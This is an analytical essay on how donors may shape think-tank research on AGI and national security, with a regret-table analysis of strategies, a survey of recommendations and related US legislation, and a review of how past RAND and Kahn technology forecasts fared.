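| Governments | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan: $250,000 or more; Qatar, United Arab Emirates: $100,000–$249,999 | United Arab Emirates, US Defense and State departments: $1 million or more; Taiwan: $250,000–$499,999 |
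| Funders of AI-safety work | Survival and Flourishing Fund: $100,000–$249,999; Open Philanthropy: $5,000–$49,999 | Coefficient Giving: $1 million or more |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear on these lists or on RAND's. Some of their largest investors do, including Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google, which invested in Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's honor roll doesn't match donors to publications, so it doesn't show who paid for *Global Foresight*. CSIS says in *Financial Information* that its publications disclose support for particular projects.

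### The 2023 dispute over RAND

In December 2023, Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* described RAND's ties to a network of technology donors and its influence on President Biden's executive order on AI. Many of the donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and worries a great deal that AI could wipe out humanity. Some RAND staff were concerned about the connection.

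VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats Politico's figure that Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023, which is more than RAND had received from all philanthropists in a year around 2020. The sum was still small beside RAND's government contracts, but a small share of RAND's income can be most of a new centre's. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* show $50 million in grants to RAND from 2020 to 2024, including $39.3 million from Good Ventures.

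RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results (DailyAI, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, 2023). That is a fair defence of advising the White House, which think tanks routinely do, but it doesn't address the complaint that a few donors had helped decide which topics were important.

In 2024 letters to federal agencies, Senator Ted Cruz argued that AI fellows working in government might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were using the fellows against competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes the letters but cautions that officials' past ties to a think tank don't prove that its donors dictated their opinions.

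Cruz's theory also complicates the first suspicion, because a donor who holds shares in an AI company has mixed interests. Alarm about AI could hurt the company by bringing rules that cost it money, or help it by bringing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic therefore doesn't show which conclusions he would want from RAND.

### Defence money and China

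The case against defence donors starts from what they stand to gain. Hartung and Semler calculate in *Profits of War* that Lockheed Martin received $313 billion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024. A $250,000 donation equals about two minutes of that revenue, so it would be an extremely good investment if it made even a small difference to what Washington bought.

Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) made this argument about CNAS, which then had at least 16 former affiliates in the Biden administration. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that advocates a less military foreign policy, so it is not neutral either.

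The best example in Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* is about drones and China. In 2016, the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a study of drone exports. The article quotes emails, first reported by The Intercept, in which CNAS's chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked "whether this is what you had in mind". The ambassador later praised the finished study. CNAS then published a report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones drove buyers to China, and it used the Emirates as an example.

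The emails show that a funder can get a report it finds useful by choosing a question whose likely answer it will like, without editing the text. Nothing in them indicates that anyone changed a finding. CNAS may already have believed the argument, and the argument may be correct.

The second suspicion applies less well to technology companies. Nvidia loses sales if fear of China leads to tighter export controls, but a company that sells AI to the Pentagon may gain from the same fear. Both may fund the same think tank, whose analysts can't please both.

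### What the think tanks reply

RAND says that donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations", and its centre that runs the AGI games repeats this on its own page. RAND also screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains staff to avoid them, requires disclosure and puts its reports through peer review.

Peer review is better at catching weak reasoning than at checking the choice of subject, because reviewers see a report only after someone has decided to write it. Smith and colleagues thank two reviewers whom they describe as colleagues. Reviewers like these may also belong to an institution that hopes the same donors will give again.

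CNAS says it gets funding from individuals, corporations, foundations and governments and publishes a list of its supporters. Having many donors helps a think tank stay independent because losing one matters less, but it helps less when most of them want roughly the same thing or one pays for a whole project.

### Looking for influence in the work

If safety donors have affected RAND, the effect is easiest to see in its choice of topics. Mitre and Predd date RAND's AGI initiative to December 2023, just after the first two large gifts. But ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier, and many organisations without this money were also starting to study AI. Still, money from these donors has allowed a RAND centre to run hundreds of games without a government client.

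Matheny's existing interests may also have attracted the money. Open Philanthropy explained its first gift partly by its admiration for his earlier work on technology and security in government and at a think tank. It was backing a president who already cared about the subject, so it had little need to persuade him. A donor who funds sympathetic people can strengthen one side of a debate even if every analyst is sincere.

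Funding staff can have a longer effect than funding one report. Open Philanthropy's gifts supported RAND's graduate school as well as the training programme, and it also paid for fellowships that placed AI specialists in think tanks and government. Politico had named Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, among the effective altruists there, and Pavel and colleagues thank him among the managers who supported their report. This shows how people with one outlook can be involved in both a policy and a set of scenarios, though not that Alstott changed either.

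These donors' interests extend beyond AI accidents. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another discretionary gift, of $2.5 million, which Matheny divided among several programmes, including a new centre for research on China.

Some assumptions also suit the donors. Pavel and colleagues begin by assuming that AGI is possible and will be transformative, so they set aside what someone who expects the technology to level off might call the most important question. But an assumption that suits a donor can still be sensible, and this one looks better given the AI of late 2026 than it did in 2023.

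The conclusions give the suspicions much less support. AI systems take power for themselves in only one of RAND's eight futures, which is few if the aim was to frighten people about rogue AI, and the report recommends American leadership as well as safety. CNAS suggested studying strikes on Chinese data centres in a project with money from AI-safety philanthropists, so defence money can't be the whole explanation for alarm about China.

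Several findings go against what a donor might want:

- Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared economies that use AI as a tool with economies where autonomous agents do much of the research. To justify giving up the agents until 2045, benefits outside the model, such as safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. That is an awkward result for a donor who wants to slow AI down, although someone who expects agents to cause extinction would find the price cheap.
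- Root found conditions in which the United States and China might cooperate, and Chessen and Martell, also at RAND, argued against a military AGI programme. Neither result would help a weapons maker much.
- CSIS, with five large weapons makers among its top corporate donors, recommended arms control for attacks on AI-assisted command systems.
- The Atlantic Council received at least $1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its next *Global Foresight* report hardly mentioned AGI.

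These examples show that donors don't always get the conclusions they want. Donors may still tend to get them, since four convenient examples are weak evidence about hundreds of reports, and some of the four may have had no money from the donor in question.

The Quincy Institute's tracker counts donations to 75 think tanks but doesn't test whether the money affects their findings. Even if reports from think tanks with defence money called for more weapons much more often than reports from the others, the cause would be unclear. The money could have influenced the reports, or weapons makers could have given to think tanks that already agreed with them.

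A better test would follow think tanks for several years before and after a donor's first large gift, and compare them with similar think tanks that received nothing. Readers who didn't know about the funding would score the topics, assumptions and recommendations separately. If RAND's case is typical, the topics would change more than the recommendations.

### What a donor list leaves out

Thirty of the 75 think tanks in the tracker disclose no donors, so the more open ones attract most of the criticism. Even their donor lists are incomplete. The Atlantic Council's honor roll, for example, includes five anonymous gifts of at least $250,000 each, totaling at least $1.75 million.

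Donor-advised funds create another gap. A donor gives money to a charity that runs such a fund and later recommends where it should go, so the recipient's list may show only the charity. Kindora's *National Philanthropic Trust* lists a $61.6 million payment to RAND from the trust, which is one of these charities, under "culture & arts". RAND's page names Coefficient Giving as the adviser behind unrestricted money from the trust, but it also lists the trust under directed gifts without naming an adviser, so a reader can't tell who chose the purpose of those gifts.

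A complete list of donors would still miss those who haven't given yet. An analyst who hopes for a grant next year, or a job at an AI company, may soften a sentence before receiving any money. Think tanks could make it easier to see how funding affects their choice of topics by publishing the proposals that nobody would fund. If RAND had ten good ideas for AI research and donors paid only for the ones about AGI, readers would learn more from seeing the rest than from a statement that donors have no influence on the findings.

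## What the scenarios told officials to do

An official who reads a set of scenarios still has to write one budget for several possible futures. One way is to list the actions the government could take, score each action in every scenario, and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. Think tanks rarely publish such scores, so the ones in this example are made up.

### Regret, hedges and no-regret options

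Suppose the government can accelerate AI development, restrict it, or build resilience by preparing industry, infrastructure and the public to withstand shocks. Nobody knows whether the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage, whether people will adopt AI so slowly that being first hardly matters, or whether people will lose control of it. The scores include costs, and 0 means the country ends up as well off as if the government had done nothing. The figures in brackets are regrets.

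| | Decisive first-mover gain | Slow adoption | Loss of control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 10 (0) | 5 (1) | −10 (15) | 15 |
| Restrict | 0 (10) | 3 (3) | 5 (0) | 10 |
| Build resilience | 6 (4) | 6 (0) | 2 (3) | 4 |

Regret is the gap between an action's score in a given world and the best action's score there. If people lose control of AI, restriction scores 5 and acceleration scores −10, so a government that accelerated has a regret of 15.

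An official who doesn't know the odds can choose the action whose largest regret is smallest, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. Here that action is resilience, with a largest regret of 4. Acceleration would be better if being first is decisive, and restriction would be better if people lose control, but resilience is never much worse than the best choice.

If acceleration's score under a decisive first-mover gain rises from 10 to 22 and all other scores stay the same, resilience has a regret of 16 and restriction has a regret of 22. Acceleration's largest regret is still 15, so acceleration becomes the choice under the rule. Changing this one score changes the strategy, and the analysts can't agree on first-mover advantage.

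Even an option nobody would choose can have this effect. If the 10 is restored and officials also consider a reckless sabotage campaign that scores 22 if being first is decisive and −20 otherwise, the rule rejects sabotage because its largest regret is 26. But adding sabotage raises the best score if being first is decisive to 22, so resilience's regret rises to 16 and the rule selects acceleration again. Officials should be wary of any set of options that includes one with a spectacular possible payoff.

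An official willing to guess at the odds can compare the policies' average results instead. If slow adoption is impossible, accelerating beats building resilience only when a decisive gain is more than three times as likely as a loss of control.

A no-regret option is worth taking in every world, whichever strategy the government picks. Repairing hospital software would be one if it added 1 to every score in the table, after costs. Resilience as a whole strategy is a hedge. It also scores above 0 in every world, but it uses money and attention that, in two worlds, the government would wish it had spent on acceleration or restriction.

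Think tanks often use "no regret" more loosely. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears. This test compares an investment only with doing nothing, so a programme can pass it even if the money would be better spent elsewhere.

### Plans for the worst case

Chorev and Predd begin *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) by noting how often events have overturned presidents' plans. Before the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush meant to reduce American commitments abroad. Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions began, and Biden wanted a stable relationship with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the underlying forces but hadn't planned for the most difficult forms they might take.

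Chorev and Predd expect AI to cause even greater disruption. They want leaders, whether optimistic or doubtful about the technology, to be ready to change their plans this decade. Mitre and Predd also argue against waiting, on the grounds that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and armed forces whether or not a company reaches AGI soon.

Taken literally, assuming the worst would mean choosing the action whose worst score is highest. In the table, that action is resilience, with a worst score of 2, and it would still be resilience if the prize for being first rose from 10 to 1,000. Few governments would ignore a prize that large. Chorev and Predd don't apply the rule that strictly either, since they also want steps that would "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

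Their title also leaves open which outcome is worst. Officials will want to speed up AI development if they most fear a Chinese victory, and slow it down if they most fear losing control. The advice is much more useful as a case for contingency plans, because the government can write plans for both outcomes and wait to see which it needs.

Many people outside RAND agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum held at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The participants, about 80 in all, included two Democratic members of Congress and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. They called planning a "no-regrets" step because it gives officials practice before a crisis and doesn't depend on predicting that AGI is near. They doubted that a Manhattan Project for AI would work, since most of the research is private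 and spread around the world.

The federation drew six policy options from the forum, without claiming that any participant endorsed them:

- Define advanced AI by what it can do, and choose signposts to match.
- Give the government its own ability to test models.
- Run more wargames and write more contingency plans.
- Set up trusted channels through which AI developers can report incidents.
- Create a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.
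- Work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

Planning takes little effort, but it can still do harm. A leaked plan to seize AI laboratories would make companies less willing to report accidents. Having only one plan is also dangerous. In 1914 Germany's generals had a single up-to-date war plan, which required an attack on France, even though the crisis had begun in the Balkans. If the only finished plan for an AI emergency is for a Chinese attack, officials under pressure may use it even when a rogue program caused the emergency.

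### Surviving the transition

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means surviving it before deciding how to respond. Missile submarines helped make this possible during the Cold War, so neither superpower had to fire at the first warning. Developments like this inspired Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy.

The paper argues that an all-out race is dangerous and is driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that a rival has less to gain by attacking it and American progress can continue. It also recommends developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities as they change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes and to leave American leaders as many long-term options as possible.

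This is close to the resilience row in the table, which is weakest in the case of a decisive first-mover gain. The score of 6 there assumes that defences would mostly hold against a rival with AGI. If they failed and the score fell to 0, resilience's largest regret would rise to 10, equal to restriction's and still below acceleration's. The case for resilience therefore holds even if the estimate of defence is quite wrong, but not if being first is scored at 22.

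Jackson makes an economic case for resilience, starting from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, failures combine in ways nobody foresees, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Because companies and governments are now putting AI agents into such systems, Jackson expects frequent accidents, most of them far short of catastrophe, to offset part of the economic gains from AI.

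Jackson describes four futures between radical abundance and human extinction. AI brings large benefits in all four, but they differ in how much accidents, misuse and disruption offset those benefits.

Jackson's claim that a careful latecomer could overtake the leader is strongest when precautions barely reduce the latecomer's gains and the leader's early start doesn't increase its later ones. Suppose one country starts using advanced AI now, gains 10 units a year and loses 4 to accidents. A more careful country starts two years later, gains 10 and loses only 2. Eight years after the first country started, both have 48 units, and the careful one then moves ahead. But it never catches up if its precautions reduce its gains by 2 a year, or if the early start lets the leader improve its AI enough to gain 14 a year.

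Much of the work would fall to people outside the federal government. Jackson compares it to civil defence and to preparations against terrorism after 2001, in which individuals, companies, cities and states all took part. Much remains to be done. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

### Nine recommendations from CNAS

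CNAS has a more competitive list. *Superpowers and AGI* tells American policymakers to:

- balance near-term and long-term bets on AI
- keep American resources and technology from helping China develop AI
- open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, with AGI on the agenda
- track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading models
- hold an exercise on when and how the United States might block a Chinese AGI programme
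- be ready to steal China's AGI, or work out how to copy it, if China builds it first
- push back against the spread of authoritarian states' digital infrastructure
- offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy, without needlessly restricting their choices
- build programmes that cushion AGI's effects on society

The reasoning behind the list is that AGI wouldn't automatically bring dominance, so Washington should prepare for each stage of a long contest. Balancing spending between research and applying today's AI is a hedge, since the research money will pay off if AGI comes early and the rest will pay off if it comes late. The social programmes are the item on the list closest to Jackson's resilience.

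Preparing to steal AGI would be a U.S. hedge against a Chinese lead. A stolen model would be worth more to the United States than to most thieves, because running it takes computing power and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's, according to Egan and colleagues at CNAS. Stokes also argues that China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify the theft.

But spies would need to get into Chinese laboratories well before anyone knew whether the theft was necessary. The access needed to copy a model may also be enough to damage it, and a Chinese security officer who found an intruder couldn't easily tell which was the plan. A measure meant to make sabotage unnecessary could therefore look like preparation for sabotage, especially beside an exercise on stopping China's programme. CNAS would have diplomats building trust in Beijing at the same time. The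 Cold War powers spied and negotiated at once, so the combination isn't hopeless, but the spying could undermine the diplomacy, a risk that a list of nine separate items doesn't show.

### The advice that keeps coming back

Several ideas recur in these reports and in the players' requests in RAND's games: technical experts in government, better monitoring of AI, infrastructure that can withstand an attack, and communication channels with China. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people attend the same meetings. Each idea is still worth testing for whether the government could come to regret it.

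Hiring technical experts is the strongest recommendation. The government would need people who can check a company's claims in any of the worlds in the table, and Beijing would be unlikely to see the hiring as a threat. Egan and colleagues want proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that this would cost at least $84 million a year, less than a thousandth of the $100 billion that an Apollo-sized programme would cost.

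Finding experts for government posts is harder than approving the posts. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office audit described in Oliverio (2026), *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. A plan that relies on government experts needs a way to compete with AI companies' salaries.

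Monitoring China carries a larger risk than monitoring American developers, who lose some time and secrecy. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Pentagon how well it could detect secret Chinese data centres from signs such as power use, cooling and chip shipments. His letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy* (2026), presents this as a way to avoid surprise. But a list of hidden data centres would also serve as a list of targets, and after the CNAS report a Chinese planner has reason to see it that way.

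Arms control offers a precedent for making such monitoring acceptable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the reconnaissance satellites each used to check the other's compliance with arms limits. Without a similar agreement on AI, better monitoring may lead China to hide more.

The case for stronger infrastructure depends on what the government strengthens. Repairs to widely used software are unlikely to alarm Beijing, since they also protect Chinese users of that software. Hardening data centres could look more threatening, since a country that can absorb retaliation has less to fear from striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to counter hostile AI has the same problem, because a tool that disables enemy drones in defence could also disable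 them at the start of an invasion.

A channel to Beijing takes almost no resources to set up. Participants in the Capitol forum distinguished escalation over AI from escalation through AI. In the first, a state takes drastic steps to gain the technology or deny it to others. In the second, the use of AI in cyber operations or military decisions causes a misunderstanding. A channel helps more with misunderstandings, since one side can explain that its system malfunctioned. It also gives each side a way to deceive the other or stall. Deception or stalling would do the most harm if officials delayed their own defences while waiting for a reply, so they should agree beforehand not to.

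A small number of officials would also have to divide their attention among all of these measures. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that AGI will arrive unevenly and that its effects will depend on how well institutions absorb it. He wants vastly more effort put into absorbing the AI that already exists. Teddy Collins, in the same conversation, points out that the Pentagon has limited bureaucratic capacity, so preparing for near-term automation may leave less of it for preparing for something more drastic.

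This objection is strong against a separate AGI bureaucracy but weak against hiring experts or repairing software, which help with both. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for aims that rival strategists share, including enough stability among competing powers to let them build something better. Shared aims make it easier to start work, but someone still has to decide what not to do.

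### What Congress and the Pentagon took up

The clearest sign of official interest is the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress told the Pentagon to set up by 1 April 2026. The requirement is in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence bill. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the deputy heads of the armed services sit on it.

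The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than today's, including AGI. It must study how AI may develop, what adversaries may do with it, and how people could override it. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the report must have a public version. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

This sounds much like what RAND and CNAS had wanted. But Senator Mike Rounds had introduced a bill for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", with the same April deadline, on 31 July 2025 (Rounds 2025). RAND published its report on the Two Moonshots game that October, so the report can't have inspired the bill.

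RAND could have had influence in other ways. Mitre had testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee four months before Rounds's bill went to the full committee, and Girven says the players in RAND's games include policymakers. But other people were making the same case. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had urged the federal government to plan for AI threats, including loss of control, a year before the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists the new committee among its successes in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA*.

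The law's wording is better evidence of the scenarios' influence than its timing. Section 1535 doesn't mention wargames, tabletop exercises, playbooks or a channel to China. It calls for an analysis of AI's "forecasted trajectory", the kind of prediction that scenario writers usually avoid. Security analysts may well have helped persuade Congress that AGI was a proper subject for the Pentagon, but the text shows little sign of their scenarios.

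Representative Pat Harrigan's proposed amendment to the next defence bill is much more like RAND's work. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon run exercises about AGI, write response plans for the crises in them, and then identify gaps in its authority, relationships and staff. RAND's notetakers look for much the same things. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and staff would spend 90 days or more at AI laboratories. The amendment would also have the Pentagon assess a centralised, secure project to build AGI, an idea that Chessen and Martell at RAND had opposed, so Harrigan evidently drew on more than one school of thought. The amendment is his proposal and does not commit anyone else.

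It is harder to tell whether the existing committee has done anything. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that it had met or even existed, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who may write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the difficult questions.

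Banks's letter is more encouraging because it raises the right questions for testing a scenario. Besides asking about hidden data centres, Banks asks whether AI that improves itself could give one country a lasting lead, the assumption behind the 22 in the example. Banks also asks how Chinese officials think about AGI and how China might sabotage American AI, and requested a staff briefing within 60 days. The letter doesn't name a think tank.

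Other decisions resemble the advice without showing that it had any effect:

- The same defence bill told the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, as Lawfare explains. Think tanks had called for better security, but so had the AI companies' own experience of foreign spying.
- Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI talks in May 2026, as players in RAND's games had wanted. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before those games.
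- In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The Capitol forum had wanted definitions that separate more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones. A new name for AI in general doesn't do that.

Outside the United States, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted the exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios*. This shows that the government was willing to work through such scenarios, but not what it changed afterwards.

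The Pentagon's stated priority is speed. In a January 2026 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. This compares the regret from moving too slowly with the regret from accepting imperfect alignment, and the scores in the table would support the opposite conclusion. Hegseth may think the prize for being first is larger than those scores imply, or the harm from poorly aligned AI smaller. The steering committee's public report would be a good place to explain which.

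## How earlier forecasts and scenarios fared

The Pentagon's steering committee has to analyse where AI is heading. Since the early 1960s, American defence researchers have been predicting when machine intelligence would arrive, and some of their work is now old enough to check.

### What counts as success

A forecast with a date is fairly easy to judge. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a published discussion among scholars about the coming decades, the oceanographer Roger Revelle correctly predicted that by 2000 the air would contain about 25 percent more carbon dioxide than in 1900. He was much less sure about the climate, expecting warming of either a few tenths of a degree or three or four degrees, depending on which theory was right. The actual warming was a little over half a degree.

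Revelle also did well by the standard proposed in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a 1977 paper, which is how well a forecast separates genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. He was specific about carbon dioxide, which could be worked out from trends in fuel use, and gave a wide range of temperatures because scientists did not yet understand the climate well enough to narrow it.

Scenarios need a different test when their writers say they aren't predicting anything. It seems fair to ask whether a set of scenarios included something like what happened, and whether it led readers to questions that later mattered. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the 1967 discussion, wanted several futures considered, partly because any single projection might be wrong and partly because looking at only one could keep people from seeing better ones.

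Vague scenarios can easily pass that test. A set with one future where AI changes everything and another where it changes little will cover almost any outcome, but it won't help an official prepare. Scenario writers therefore deserve more credit for covering an event if they described it specifically enough to suggest a response.

### RAND's panel of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer describe a RAND survey of experts' forecasts for up to 50 years ahead. They approached about 150 experts, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. The experts formed six panels, on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons.

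The survey used the Delphi technique, which RAND had developed to avoid the way a confident speaker or a famous name can sway a committee meeting. The experts never met as a group, but filled in four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds they saw a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons people gave for disagreeing, and could then change their own answers.

Gordon and Helmer reported the median date for each event, and the range covering the middle half of the answers.

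| Forecast | Median date (middle half of answers) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–1997) | Computers helped planners, but people still made most decisions |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No commercial fusion plant by 2000 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | No such machine by 2000 |
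| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | Vaccines against particular diseases only |
| World population of about 5.1 billion | 2000 | About 6.1 billion |

Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, but replaced this with the question about IQ tests because it was too ambiguous. In the last round, they explained that the machine only had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. AI models that could do this came into wide use in 2023, so the median forecast was more than 30 years too early.

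Growing agreement among the panel made this forecast worse. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 in the third round, which included the right date, but narrowed to 1984 to 2000 in the fourth. The clearer wording may explain some of the change, but answers converged throughout the survey. On questions the panels answered more than once, the middle half typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer admitted that their method exerted a "milder form of anonymous social pressure" than a meeting would.

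The panel also got the order of events wrong. It expected the high-IQ machine to arrive before people could print newspapers at home from a remote source. Gordon and Helmer mention home-printed newspapers only in their picture of 2100, but the internet brought newspapers into homes in the 1990s.

The survey looks better if you judge it by its questions. Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment caused by machines would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. The others thought measures such as retraining would prevent the worst. Players in RAND's economic games had much the same argument 60 years later.

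But a worry can remain worth studying for decades without coming true. By 1967, a participant in Bell's discussion was recalling that government statisticians had found no sign of mass job losses from automation and had turned out to know more than the alarmists. An official who had acted on the 1964 forecast would have prepared at least half a century too early.

### How a bad record can look worse

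Bauman (2020) reviewed the survey for RAND in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* She credits the panels with foreseeing artificial organs and automatic translation, but notes that they were about 80 years off on population, since they didn't expect 8 billion people until 2100.

She also says that one panelist predicted that people would control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. In the original, gravity control was a group forecast, with the science panel's median answer putting it before 2100. Gordon and Helmer added the floating troops after going through the other panels' answers for possible weapons.

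Early AI forecasts have often been distorted in retelling. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. People often quote this as a prediction of human-level AI, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some problem-solving and jobs that require face-to-face contact. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

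Some early forecasts of AI were indeed optimistic. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and solving the hardest problems in science. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

In a 1972 survey, taken as opinion was changing, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Twenty-seven percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50 years, meaning after 2022. The last group looks closest to right. The respondents worked in or near the field and had seen several more years of slow progress than RAND's panel.

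### The Year 2000

Herman Kahn became known as a nuclear strategist at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute, another think tank. In 1967 he and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the best-known works of professional futurism. They wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century".

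Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate the list. They judged fewer than half of the innovations to have arrived on time. The most successful entries included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The least successful included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

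Whether this is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) inferred this from their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which implies chances of between 17 and 83 percent. If the first 100 were all likelier than that, at least 83 of them should have come true, but only about 45 did.

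As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same innovations, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better than their contemporaries would have. Many entries were also vague enough for the judges to disagree about them. But the innovations listed as very likely should still be judged as predictions, despite the disclaimer at the front of the book. So should a think tank's statements to officials about what is coming, even if the think tank says it isn't making predictions.

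Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in any other field. The steadily falling price of computers probably made their spread easier to foresee. RAND's panel had attempted the harder task of predicting when computers would become intelligent. Forecasters in the 1960s predicted the growth in the number of computers fairly well, but were poor at predicting what computers would be able to do.

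### Four studies from 2017 to 2021

In July 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard's Belfer Center published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a study for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA's director at the time was Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND. Allen and Chan compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, cyber tools and biotechnology, and looked for lessons in how governments had managed each.

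Allen and Chan warned that AI-made forgeries of audio and video would improve, get cheaper and undermine trust in many institutions. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with forged versions of senior colleagues. Allen and Chan had identified the method nearly seven years earlier, though one fraud doesn't prove a general loss of trust. They also concluded that government would have to both promote and restrain commercial AI, which fairly describes what the US government has done in 2026.

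Allen and Chan's examples of security uses for existing AI included analysing satellite images and defending computer networks. A month before they published, Google researchers had described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Anyone would have struggled to see its importance that quickly.

Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn wrote *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* for RAND in 2018. They drew on workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security, and looked ahead to 2040. They thought AI might make mobile missiles and submarines easier to find, and so weaken each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack. A country could act on this fear even if its rival's AI didn't work well. They also worried that commanders might rely on an AI adviser that an enemy had tampered with.

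It is too early to say whether Geist and Lohn were right about 2040, but governments have taken up part of the subject. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was easier to agree on than the problem Geist and Lohn emphasised, which was the use of AI to find a rival's nuclear weapons. A country can do this while keeping humans in charge of its own weapons.

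*Global Trends 2040*, which the National Intelligence Council published in spring 2021, is the most general of the four. The council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence community, examined trends in population, the environment, the economy and technology, then wrote five scenarios. It based them on three questions: how severe global challenges would become, how countries and other actors would deal with one another, and what governments would prioritize.

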